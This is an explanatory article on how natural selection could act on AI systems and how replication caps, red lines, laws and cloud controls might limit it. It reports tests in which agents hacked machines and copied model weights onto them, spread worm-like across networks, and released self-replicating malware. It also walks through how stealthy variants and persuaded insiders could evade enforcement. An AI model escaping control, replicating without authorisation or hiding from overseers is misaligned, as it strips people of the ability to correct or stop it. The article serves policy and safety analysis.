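# Preventing or steering natural selection among AI systems

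## How AI systems could come to evolve, and where one can intervene

In natural selection, traits that help their bearers leave more copies of themselves become more common over generations. Biologists developed the idea to explain plants and animals, but it doesn't depend on cells or DNA, and scholars have applied it to ideas, languages and technologies. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts Farmer and Belin's 1991 argument that artificial organisms might one day direct their own evolution, taking over that role from humans.

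In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would fill the world with AI systems that spread at people's expense. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Proposed remedies range from a cap on copying, which one company could adopt for its own products, to a single authority over the whole world. A remedy works either by removing something natural selection needs or by redirecting selection, so judging one requires knowing what natural selection needs.

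### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual list of conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. In a 1985 version, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he called the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient. If all three are necessary, selection stops when any one of them fails.

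*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) offers two new formulations of these conditions. Hendrycks takes from it the refinement that the trait itself must help cause its bearers to leave more copies. A chatbot that spreads only because its owner had a bigger advertising budget does not meet this condition.

What counts as a copy is less obvious for software than for animals. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers AI devices that parents might hand down to their children, and requires only a transfer of algorithms from one device to another for reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the replicator, which passes on its structure in copies, from the interactor, which interacts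 with its environment as a cohesive whole. For AI, the weights file is a replicator, and the interactor is the running agent, including its weights, instructions, memory and tools. Ten thousand identical instances of one model are therefore copies of a single variant, but giving each instance different instructions may produce ten thousand variants.

AI systems can inherit much more than weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count prompts (the written instructions an AI system works from), memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights that adjust a model without replacing it), tools, code and policies as heritable. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A single agent that rewrites itself is not a population, but if someone copies it, the copy starts with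 everything the first one picked up. A lineage is a group of AI systems linked by descent, each inheriting weights, code, instructions or memory from an earlier one. Hendrycks argues that heredity occurs even when a developer trains every model from scratch, because it requires only that generations resemble each other, and the next model reuses the architecture, data and training environments that worked for the last one.

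People can easily create variation among AI systems by retraining models for their own purposes, merging them and writing new instructions, and AI agents can now do some of this themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that Lo and Zhao describe, agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's own institute, stresses that AI systems, unlike biological organisms, could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for helpful random mutations.

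Lo and Zhao have modelled mathematically how much this could affect the speed of adaptation. In their model, a population that adapts by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, the time no longer depends on the starting mix. If they can also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, adaptation is faster still, provided the learning is effective. This result is theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect in a wild population of AI systems, but it is a reason to doubt that evolution is always slow.

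The remaining condition is unequal reproduction. Rana and Singh list the pressures that could produce it: rewards in training, benchmark scores, user engagement, market performance, survival, and evasion of controls. Being useful to people helps an AI system spread, and Hendrycks adds that merely looking useful does too. He also imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other embedded in a company's daily operations. When the owner next cuts costs, the first is far more likely to be shut down, even if neither system has any wish to survive.

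### Two variants and their growth factors

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an office assistant. Of these, 990 perform a slow safety check before acting, and the other ten are a variant that skips it. Customers like speed, so the number of copies that skip the check grows by a factor of 1.2 each month, while the number that perform it grows by a factor of 1.1. This difference in growth is an alignment cost, the growth or performance that an AI system loses by serving human interests or obeying limits.

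If *q* is the hasty variant's share this month, its share next month is

*q*′ = 1.2*q* / (1.2*q* + 1.1(1 − *q*)).

This calculation uses Lo and Zhao's method for two lineages, with growth factors made up for illustration. The ratio of hasty to cautious copies starts at 1 to 99 and rises each month by a factor of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. The two variants are equally common after 53 months, and the hasty one makes up 99% of the population after 106.

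Cautious copies can lose share without any of them failing. By month 53 their number has grown from 990 to about 155,000, so their makers may well think they are doing well. If the same two variants run on a fixed stock of 1,000 machines, the shares change exactly as before, but the number of cautious copies falls to about ten by month 106. Halving the growth penalty from alignment, so that cautious copies multiply by 1.15 each month, delays the crossing point from month 53 to month 108. The drift stops only if the penalty is eliminated, and it reverses only if caution makes copies grow faster.

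Constant growth factors are a simplification. In Lo and Zhao's model, the environment is in one of two states in each period, and only individuals that acted the right way for that state leave offspring. Suppose fast work succeeds in four months out of five and careful work in the fifth, and each successful copy leaves two. A lineage whose copies all work fast doubles every month until the first month that favors careful work, when it dies out. If 80% of the copies work fast and 20% work carefully, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in a fast month and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in a careful one, which compounds to roughly 21% growth a month, while a lineage split evenly stays the same size.

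Lo and Zhao prove that if fast work succeeds with probability *p*, the fastest-growing lineage works fast a fraction *p* of the time. Performance in the usual conditions is therefore a poor guide to what will spread, because a rare bad month can wipe out the lineage that usually does best. Anyone who can change how often careful work succeeds can also change which behaviour spreads.

### Breeder and ecosystem settings

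Who can change how AI systems evolve depends on who controls the copying. Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings, and most later writers use their distinction. In a breeder setting, humans decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria. In an ecosystem setting, AI systems copy themselves, and which of them persist depends on the environment rather than on human choice. These settings are two ends of a scale. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) sets out the position of the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who hold that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents, and who place present AI near the domesticated end. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) contests that placement.

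Three cases, all of them illustrations, show how the scale works.

The first case is a breeder setting, in which a company trains several candidate models, tests them, releases one and builds the next generation from it. People authorise every copy and can write down the selection criterion. Hendrycks objects that the choice is less free than it looks, since a firm in a race picks whatever keeps it competitive. On that view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He has a point about the pressure, but the firm can still resist it, and a regulator knows which firm to contact.

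An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is an intermediate case. If thousands of people modify it, and the most popular modifications become the starting point for further ones, a person is still responsible for each copy, but nobody sets the selection criterion for the whole population. Variants spread if they attract downloads, for whatever reason, and the original developer cannot recall them.

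A program that rented its own server, paid the bill from what it earned online, and started a second copy whenever it had money to spare would have four of the five properties that Rana and Singh want regulators to check for: it would create new instances by itself, its code and memory would persist in them, it would face a selection pressure (earn more than the rent or stop running), and it would have access to the outside world through payment systems and cloud services. Any means of variation, even sloppy edits to its own instructions, would supply the fifth. This is the ecosystem setting, in which humans are involved only as customers and server providers, though a provider could still refuse to host the program.

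### What the remedies act on

Hendrycks expects selection to harm people because competition shapes which AI systems they adopt. Companies and armies that let AI make more decisions with less checking outdo those that hold back, and an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. The agents that multiply will tend to be "selfish", meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. One careful developer cannot fix this, because a rival's less scrupulous product will displace the careful one. He names three kinds of remedy, all of which he considers imperfect: carefully designing AI agents' motivations, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

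That argument needs more than Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks's own examples of things that meet them include car designs, legal systems and musical genres, which people don't worry about. He answers that these are not agents that could displace humanity, and he grants that the open question is how intense selection among AI systems will be. He says selection is stronger when AI systems adapt quickly, when there are many different ones, and when economic or international competition is fierce. People might be able to change each of these factors.

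His three kinds of remedy differ in whether they are placed in the agent's aims, around its actions, or in society. What a remedy acts on is a better guide than its placement to whether it interrupts selection.

| The remedy acts on | For example | Effect in the office-assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| The number of copies | A cap on replication | Fewer copies of both variants; the shares move as before, unless the cap hits one variant harder |
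| The resources for copying | Limits on what AI systems may spend or own | A lower growth factor for any variant that pays for its own copies |
| Variation | Locked goals, limits on self-modification | The hasty variant never arises |
| The criterion of selection | Choosing systems for human-friendly traits | Caution pays, so the cautious variant has the higher growth factor |
| Competition itself | Agreements among states and companies | Nobody has to prefer the hasty variant in order to keep up |

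Some proposals fit more than one row. For example, aligned AI systems acting as police would both remove copies and change which traits are advantageous. The extreme case in the last row is a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent threats to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2004 as an answer to harmful evolution. Müller and colleagues mostly propose measures from the other rows. They would control replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection so that deception is no longer an advantage.

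The cap in the first row would leave the composition of the population unchanged if it fell equally on everything, but real caps do not. If enforcement removes half of the ordinary copies in each round but only 45% of those that hide well, the survival rate of the hiders is a tenth higher, and they grow from 1% of the population to half of it in 49 rounds, provided any copies are left by then. The HUN-REN Centre makes the same point in its summary, using antibiotics and pesticides as examples, and concludes that human control over the reproduction of AI has to be "absolute and complete". This very demanding standard explains why proposals that begin with rules for one company so often end with rules for the whole world. A developer can apply any of the measures in the first four rows to its own lineages, but not to the other ten copies in the thousand if those belong to somebody else.

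Intervening too little risks value drift, a gradual change in a civilisation's guiding values that nobody chose, while intervening too much risks value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. Hendrycks describes an extreme form of drift in which AI systems that can edit their own values lose out if they care about anything besides spreading, until the only systems left are those that care solely about spreading. To illustrate lock-in, he asks what would have happened if advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s with that decade's racial and sexual prejudices written into its objectives.

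## What counts as self-replication, and how far it must be held down

Anyone who wants to cap copying has to decide what to count, and people use the word "self-replication" for at least four different things.

The most ordinary kind of copying is an agent starting sub-agents. An agent with a large job may launch ten more instances of the same model and give each a part of the work. This is authorised copying, since the people responsible for the system permit it. They also control the machines and can stop the instances when they like.

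Autonomous replication means an AI system making a working copy of itself, and keeping it running, without a human authorising that copy, so copying the weights alone doesn't count. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses much the same idea of a model that deploys and propagates itself without human control. An agent might copy its weights to another machine and start them there without permission, but such a copy may not last long, because it stops as soon as the machine's owner notices it or nobody pays for the server. A copy that secures its own running costs, by earning money or by taking over other people's computers, is much harder to get rid of.

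Lastly, an agent could build a successor that differs from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* collects evidence that AI systems already speed up AI development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, Anthropic calls the possible end point "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs, builds and trains a more capable successor by itself. The successor belongs to the same lineage but isn't a copy. A cap on the number of copies would do little to limit this process, because a model that builds one successor and then stops running leaves the number unchanged.

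### Hard cases

In most experiments on self-replication, a person tells the agent to copy itself. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* treats this as the main caveat about one early study, whose models were only following instructions.

Whether following such an order counts as autonomous replication depends on what the person had the right to allow. A hobbyist who tells an open-weight model to copy itself to a second computer at home has authorised the copy. If the hobbyist instead tells it to spread to strangers' computers and pass the order on, the owners of those computers haven't agreed, and no human decides whether to make the later copies. Selection among these copies works just as it would if the agent had started unprompted, so they should count as autonomous replication even though a person gave the first order. But a test in which someone gives the order can't show how likely an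 agent is to start copying itself when nobody asks.

Copies made through persuasion are harder to classify, such as when an agent talks a user into downloading its weights and running them at home. A mathematical biologist writing as alexwasburne points out in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that tools have always replicated with human help, from obsidian blades to mobile phones. If the user understands the request and has the right to agree, the copy is authorised and people are still selecting, though they may now be selecting for persuasiveness. If the agent lied, or talked an employee into smuggling the weights out of a company, the copy is unauthorised. A rule that counted only the copies an agent makes with its own commands would miss the smuggled weights and so favour persuasive lineages.

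Some agents might move rather than multiply. *Self-replication AI already can do it* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trial in which researchers announced in a file on the system that the old version would be permanently shut down because it might replicate. They gave no direct order to copy. An agent that moves to a new machine and deletes the original leaves the population the same size, but it has still escaped and can start copying later.

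An agent can also copy everything except its weights. *Personality self-replicators*, another LessWrong post, describes agents that spread by copying their prompts and character. One commenter points out that such an agent could change its prompt at will or switch to another model, but probably couldn't retrain itself usefully. Since copies inherit their instructions and memory, these agents would form a lineage and could evolve. But they would be easier to stop as long as they depended on a company's model, because the company could refuse to serve them.

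An AI can also spread a self-replicating program without copying itself, and this has already happened in testing. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model were told to rewrite the same software with competing objectives. The agents released self-replicating malware against one another. Since only the malware copied itself, the experiment is evidence about what agents will do under pressure, but not about whether they can replicate.

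### The reproduction number

The danger from an escaped copy depends largely on how many more copies it makes. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies each copy makes, and epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. The values of R in the examples below are made up, but the arithmetic holds for any replicator.

Suppose one copy escapes and R is 0.8. On average it leaves 0.8 copies, which leave 0.64, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies. If instead ten copies escape in every generation, and each copy lasts for one generation, the population settles at 50, because 50 copies leave 40 and ten more arrive. If R is 1.1, the population grows by a tenth each generation and doubles about every 7 generations, even if no more copies escape.

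| R | Copies from one escape, counting itself | Population if ten copies escape per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | No limit | No limit; eventually doubles about every 7 generations |

An increase in R from 0.8 to 0.95 looks minor, but it quadruples the population. A safe target is therefore well below 1.

The faster copies would spread without interference, the larger the share that enforcement has to prevent. To keep the average below one new copy per existing copy, enforcement has to prevent over two thirds of new copies if each copy would otherwise leave three, and over nine tenths if each would leave ten. That standard is demanding, but weaker than the "absolute and complete" control that the HUN-REN Centre asks for.

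The average R can be below 1 even when some variants have an R above 1. For example, among 1,000 escaped copies, 990 might have an R of 0.8 and ten, which are better at hiding, might have an R of 1.1. The average is 0.803, and for 17 generations the authorities would see the population fall, to about 73. It would then grow, passing 1,000 again by generation 49, with nearly every copy descended from the ten. To prevent this, R must stay below 1 for every variant, including variants that don't exist yet.

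This is one reason a limit has to act on escapes as well as on growth after escape. Each new copy could be a variant that hides better. If one copy in 1,000 is such a variant, the steady population of 50 produces one about every 20 generations. With one escape per generation instead of ten, it takes about 200 generations.

Limiting escapes also matters because a line of copies can die out by chance. If the number of further copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average (R) of 1.1, the descendants of a single escaped copy die out about 82% of the time. With ten escapes, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 14%. Once a line is established, however, preventing further escapes does little. At an R of 1.1, halving the rate of escapes delays growth by only about seven generations, whereas at an R of 0.8 it permanently halves the population.

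In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined a scenario in which AI agents escape human control, multiply and acquire resources. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of such agents. METR nevertheless gave a lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat, and preferred to measure underlying abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy. If METR is right about shutdown, enforcement after escape can't be relied on to push R back below 1, so preventing escapes matters much more.

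### Early tests

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a study from Fudan University in China, claimed the first successful self-replication by AI systems. The researchers gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the tools to operate a computer. In one scenario, the model was to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down. In the other, it was to make a copy that would make further copies. Over ten trials, according to BGR, Llama produced a separate, working replica 50% of the time and Qwen 90%. The models solved some problems, such as missing files and conflicting programs, but the task was essentially to copy files and run them from a command line.

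Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the parts of self-replication separately. Their test suite, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a secure system, replicating onto other hardware, and persisting there for a long time. Five leading models of the time succeeded at many components, and performance was improving rapidly, but the researchers judged that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. AISI wants to detect these abilities early because replication may be especially difficult to reverse.

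It is hard to estimate a model's chance of replicating from its success rates on the separate stages. If there are four independent stages and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it completes all four 41% of the time. At 50% per stage, it completes all four 6% of the time. A modest improvement at each stage can therefore turn a model that rarely replicates into one that often does.

### Tests on networks in 2026

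In May 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published results for the whole process of self-replication. An agent had to break into another computer on a test network and start a working model there, together with a copy of its own prompt and control software. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reported this as the first known demonstration of its kind.

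Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6–19% of attempts. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% using a single data-centre chip. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, up from about 5% for Opus 4 in May 2025. A successful replica could then attack a new target.

The 81% is the rate at which Opus installed copies of Qwen's weights, not its own. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains, so agents running on them installed Qwen's instead. A second generation would have had Qwen's abilities, and presumably its lower success rate. The targets were also deliberately vulnerable. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'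 study finds*, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

The reproduction number R, the average number of new copies each copy leaves, depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. At 33% per attempt, a copy that gets three attempts before someone removes it leaves 0.99 copies on average, and one that gets four leaves 1.32. Even if real defences cut the rate to 2%, 51 attempts would be enough to push R above 1. Software can easily make many attempts, so R depends heavily on how long a copy survives and how many weak machines it can reach. Palisade's trials measured neither. Palisade also built a public simulator of a wider outbreak, but The Decoder reports that it assumes agents would spread as effectively in the real world as they did in the test.

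A separate team from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow came closer to self-sustaining replication. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes their prototype worm, which runs an open-weight model on the computers it has taken over to plan its next attacks. Infected machines too weak to run the model send their queries to infected machines that can, according to the researchers' site, CleverHans.

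The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that, in 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, a worm spread to 20.4 machines on average and reached up to seven generations. The researchers had given every machine at least one known vulnerability, and they ran no antivirus software, firewall or intrusion detection. The worm did not try to hide. The runs show that a replicator can sustain itself on stolen computing power, but not what its R would be on a defended network.

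### Anthropic's study of household devices

In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman asked whether an AI replicator could do without data centres. A replicator spread across television boxes and smart ovens would have no central point at which to shut it off. They ran three main experiments, but none tested the whole process on real household devices.

In one experiment a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that this setup produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes.

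The remaining experiment tested spreading across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and required no login. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence by itself. However, no model copied itself in this experiment. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and was far too large for the machines. It ran on a separate server, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out, and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine.

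Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that small models got better at the setup task when they could read notes from earlier copies. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time and the best later generation 84%. The weights stayed the same, and the improvement came from the notes. This is a small practical instance of what Lo and Zhao modelled, a lineage that adapts faster because its members pass on what they have learned.

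Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. They expect a replicator built on small models to be slow, with a doubling time of days. But a population that doubles every three days still grows a thousandfold in a month.

Critics responded within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines had no password. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. The Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration". Other sceptics in the same article argue that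 models are too big to move efficiently and couldn't find enough computing power to operate independently.

Zhou and Freeman concede part of this, calling their result an upper bound on real-world success because the test devices were open to anyone. The objection about size is also correct for the models that can do the whole job today. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes at least 22 hours. But a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 36 minutes, and Palisade's best open-weight result came from a model of that size. Better small models would weaken the objection about size but not the one about passwords, because the number of unprotected devices depends on their manufacturers and owners.

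## Legal and technical caps on replication

A cap on replication is a rule that limits how AI systems multiply, with some way of detecting violations. Lawmakers could restrict the act of copying, the ability to copy, the number of instances running at one time, or the computing power those instances use. The choice affects who has to comply and which replicators the cap fails to stop.

| The cap limits | Example of a rule | Who would answer for a breach | Main gap |
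|---|---|---|---|
| The act of copying | No copy without a human's approval | Whoever runs the agent that made the copy | Nobody sees copies on private machines |
| The ability to copy | No release of a model that can replicate by itself | The developer | Tests can miss an ability, and later changes can add one |
| Running instances | At most 10,000 at once per customer | The customer who holds the account | The total depends on what counts as an instance |
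| Computing power | A fixed allowance of chip time per agent | The customer, or the provider that sold too much | Small models need very little |

A ban on autonomous replication most directly targets what people fear and still allows authorised copying, but enforcing it requires someone to detect the copy. A cap on the ability to replicate can work earlier, because a developer can test a model before anyone else has it. UK AISI built its RepliBench tests partly for this purpose. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate, and its developer can offer that as evidence of safety. Passing every component test doesn't show that a model can replicate, and AISI doesn't claim that it does.

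A failed test is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that succeeds at copying itself 1% of the time would still fail all 300 tries in a test about 5% of the time, and even that 1% success rate can push R above 1 if each copy makes enough attempts. Müller and colleagues worry more generally that testers of a complex system can only observe its behavior, which gives them little chance of finding rare catastrophic failures.

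Limits on instances or computing power can be applied without judging what an agent can do, but they apply equally to rogue copies and office assistants. Palisade's best open-weight replicator fit on a single chip, and a computing limit tight enough to stop a replicator that small would also stop a great deal of ordinary work.

Liability is simplest to assign for the first generation of copies. If a firm's agent copies itself to a rented server without permission, the obvious party to fine is the firm that gave the agent its passwords and payment details. The developer is another if it had vouched that the model couldn't do this. By the fifth generation, the copy may be running on a stolen machine with instructions that no human wrote. In an opinion piece for the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues that responsibility becomes harder to trace when a system rewrites code or acts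 without explicit authorisation, and that law and punishment don't restrain the AI directly. The threat of a fine can still make owners careful before an escape, which is when care does the most good if R is above 1.

### Red lines

The best-known cap on replication comes from a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, where scientists from China and the West wrote the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the statement, an AI must never "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

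The words "be able to" make this a cap on ability, and "and assistance" means that a human must help with the copying as well as approve it. On a literal reading, some models have already crossed the line. In Palisade's tests, the researchers approved the copying but didn't help with it, and open-weight Qwen models still copied themselves, though only onto deliberately vulnerable machines. The scientists also included the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so their line covers an AI that builds its own successor, which a limit on the number of copies would miss.

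IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems won't cross the red lines. It also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain sizes or levels of ability. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specified that developers should make this case to their domestic authorities. None of these proposals has legal force. Senior Chinese officials heard the Beijing proposal the next day and were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

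Two months later, governments used similar but more cautious language. At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries, not including China, and a representative of the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" (*Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). They did not prohibit anything, but they promised to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which such risks become severe. The World Economic Forum (2025) again used the language of prohibition, listing unauthorised self-replication alongside breaking into computers as things AI systems must not do.

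The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Hendrycks, and it asks governments for an international political agreement by the end of 2026. Its example red lines include a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording no longer requires human assistance, so a model that copies itself unaided on a person's orders might be legal.

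The organisers present the ban only as an illustration and endorse no specific line, which may be how they attracted such varied support. Even Z.ai, the company behind the GLM-5.2 model in Anthropic's household study, signed. Experts who met to work out the details raised loss of control as one of seven areas, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) warns that they did not all agree on the specific lines under each area.

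### Rules with legal force

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission explains that companies that sign can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with the Act.

The Code treats self-replication as a hazard to assess. It lists self-replication among the abilities that may create serious risks, and again under "loss of control", meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always examine. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must repeat the assessment until every risk is acceptable. A company may therefore release a model that can replicate itself if it can defend its judgement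 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Code's security rules come closer to requiring a register of copies. Signatories keep an internal list of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model, and set up alerts for copying to devices outside their control. If weights leave secure storage, whether a thief took them or the model moved them itself, the company must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, or of forming a suspicion that is reasonably likely to be right. These rules cover files of weights but do not limit how many agents may run from one file. The rule on weights leaving secure storage does not apply to a model that anyone can download, although a serious cyberattack by such a model would still require a report.

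Developers' own policies have included replication for longer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every policy METR studied in August 2024 set thresholds for dangerous abilities, with autonomous replication among the examples. If a model approached a threshold, its developer was supposed to tighten security for the model's weights and restrict its use. These policies bind only the companies that wrote them, and those companies can change them.

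Three US states have laws on the most powerful models. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois joined California and New York when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core duties as substantially the same in all three: large developers must publish a safety framework, file reports before releasing new models, and tell the state about critical incidents.

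The Illinois law covers replication mainly as a loss of control. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk. For incident reporting, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Unauthorised access to the weights also counts, but the law firms differ on whether it must cause death or injury. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written when the Act was still a bill, applies that condition to stolen weights, while Crowell & Moring's summary of the Act does not.

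An agent that quietly copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody would therefore not count as a loss-of-control incident, though it might fall under a separate category for models that use deception. If it did count, the developer would have 72 hours to report it, or 24 if someone's life were in imminent danger, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The agent could keep copying itself during that time.

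### How a cloud provider could enforce a cap

A replicator with no hardware of its own has to rent computers or steal them. To rent, it has to go through a cloud provider, a company that sells time on its servers and can refuse a customer. Suppose a firm's agent requests a second server. A provider enforcing a cap could handle the request as follows.

1. The provider identifies the customer before anything runs. The firm shows its registration papers, and a named employee accepts responsibility for the account. An agent can't open an account of its own.
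2. The firm gives the agent an identifier. This contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the agent's weights, instructions and tools, which changes if anyone alters them. It also states who answers for the agent and how many copies it may start. The firm signs the identifier with a secret key, so nobody else can forge it.
3. The agent asks for the server and presents its identifier. The provider checks the signature and looks up whether anyone has revoked it.
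4. The provider consults a register of running instances. If the firm's limit is ten and ten are already running, it refuses. Otherwise it records the new instance and the agent that requested it.
5. The server starts with a permit that lasts one day. The provider renews the permit each day unless the firm, the developer or a regulator has revoked the signature. Without renewal, the provider stops the server and wipes its disk.

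The length of the permit has a large effect on R, the average number of new copies each copy starts. Suppose a rogue copy is running on a stolen permit it can't renew and needs five days on average to start another server. It leaves about six copies if the permit lasts 30 days, but only about 0.2 if the permit lasts one day, in which case the line dies out.

A signature shows who vouched for a program but not what the program will do. Fingerprints also work badly for agents that learn. An agent that adds to its memory every hour would need a new fingerprint every hour, so the firm will be tempted to leave memory out of the fingerprint. But memory alone can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's household study, notes from earlier copies nearly doubled a model's success rate without any change to its weights.

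The scheme also relies on agents identifying themselves as agents. A rogue copy could present no identifier and rent the server as if to host a website. Only the scheme's first step would stand in its way, and a stolen identity may be enough to get past that. Agent identifiers are more useful for keeping honest firms' agents within their limits. They would help against rogues mainly if banks, websites and other services refused to deal with unsigned agents, which would make hiding harder.

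### Rana and Singh's thresholds

Rana and Singh proposed many of these measures in a short letter published in July 2026 in response to Müller and colleagues. They argue that regulators can't control the evolution of AI systems until they can tell when a system has become able to evolve. Existing rules focus on a model's abilities and intended use, so they think these rules miss the moment when a single system becomes a population of persistent agents that can change and compete.

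They would therefore add an "evolvability risk assessment" to the usual checks, covering both the model and the software around it. The assessor would look for the five properties that would let a self-funding program evolve: it starts new instances, its memory and code persist, it varies, it faces selection, and it can act on the outside world.

Developers of "high-impact" agents would also keep lineage records covering prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, the reward models used in training, and the settings for each deployment. If a copy misbehaved, investigators could use these records to trace what it had inherited and find related agents. That would ease the liability problem where owners had kept records.

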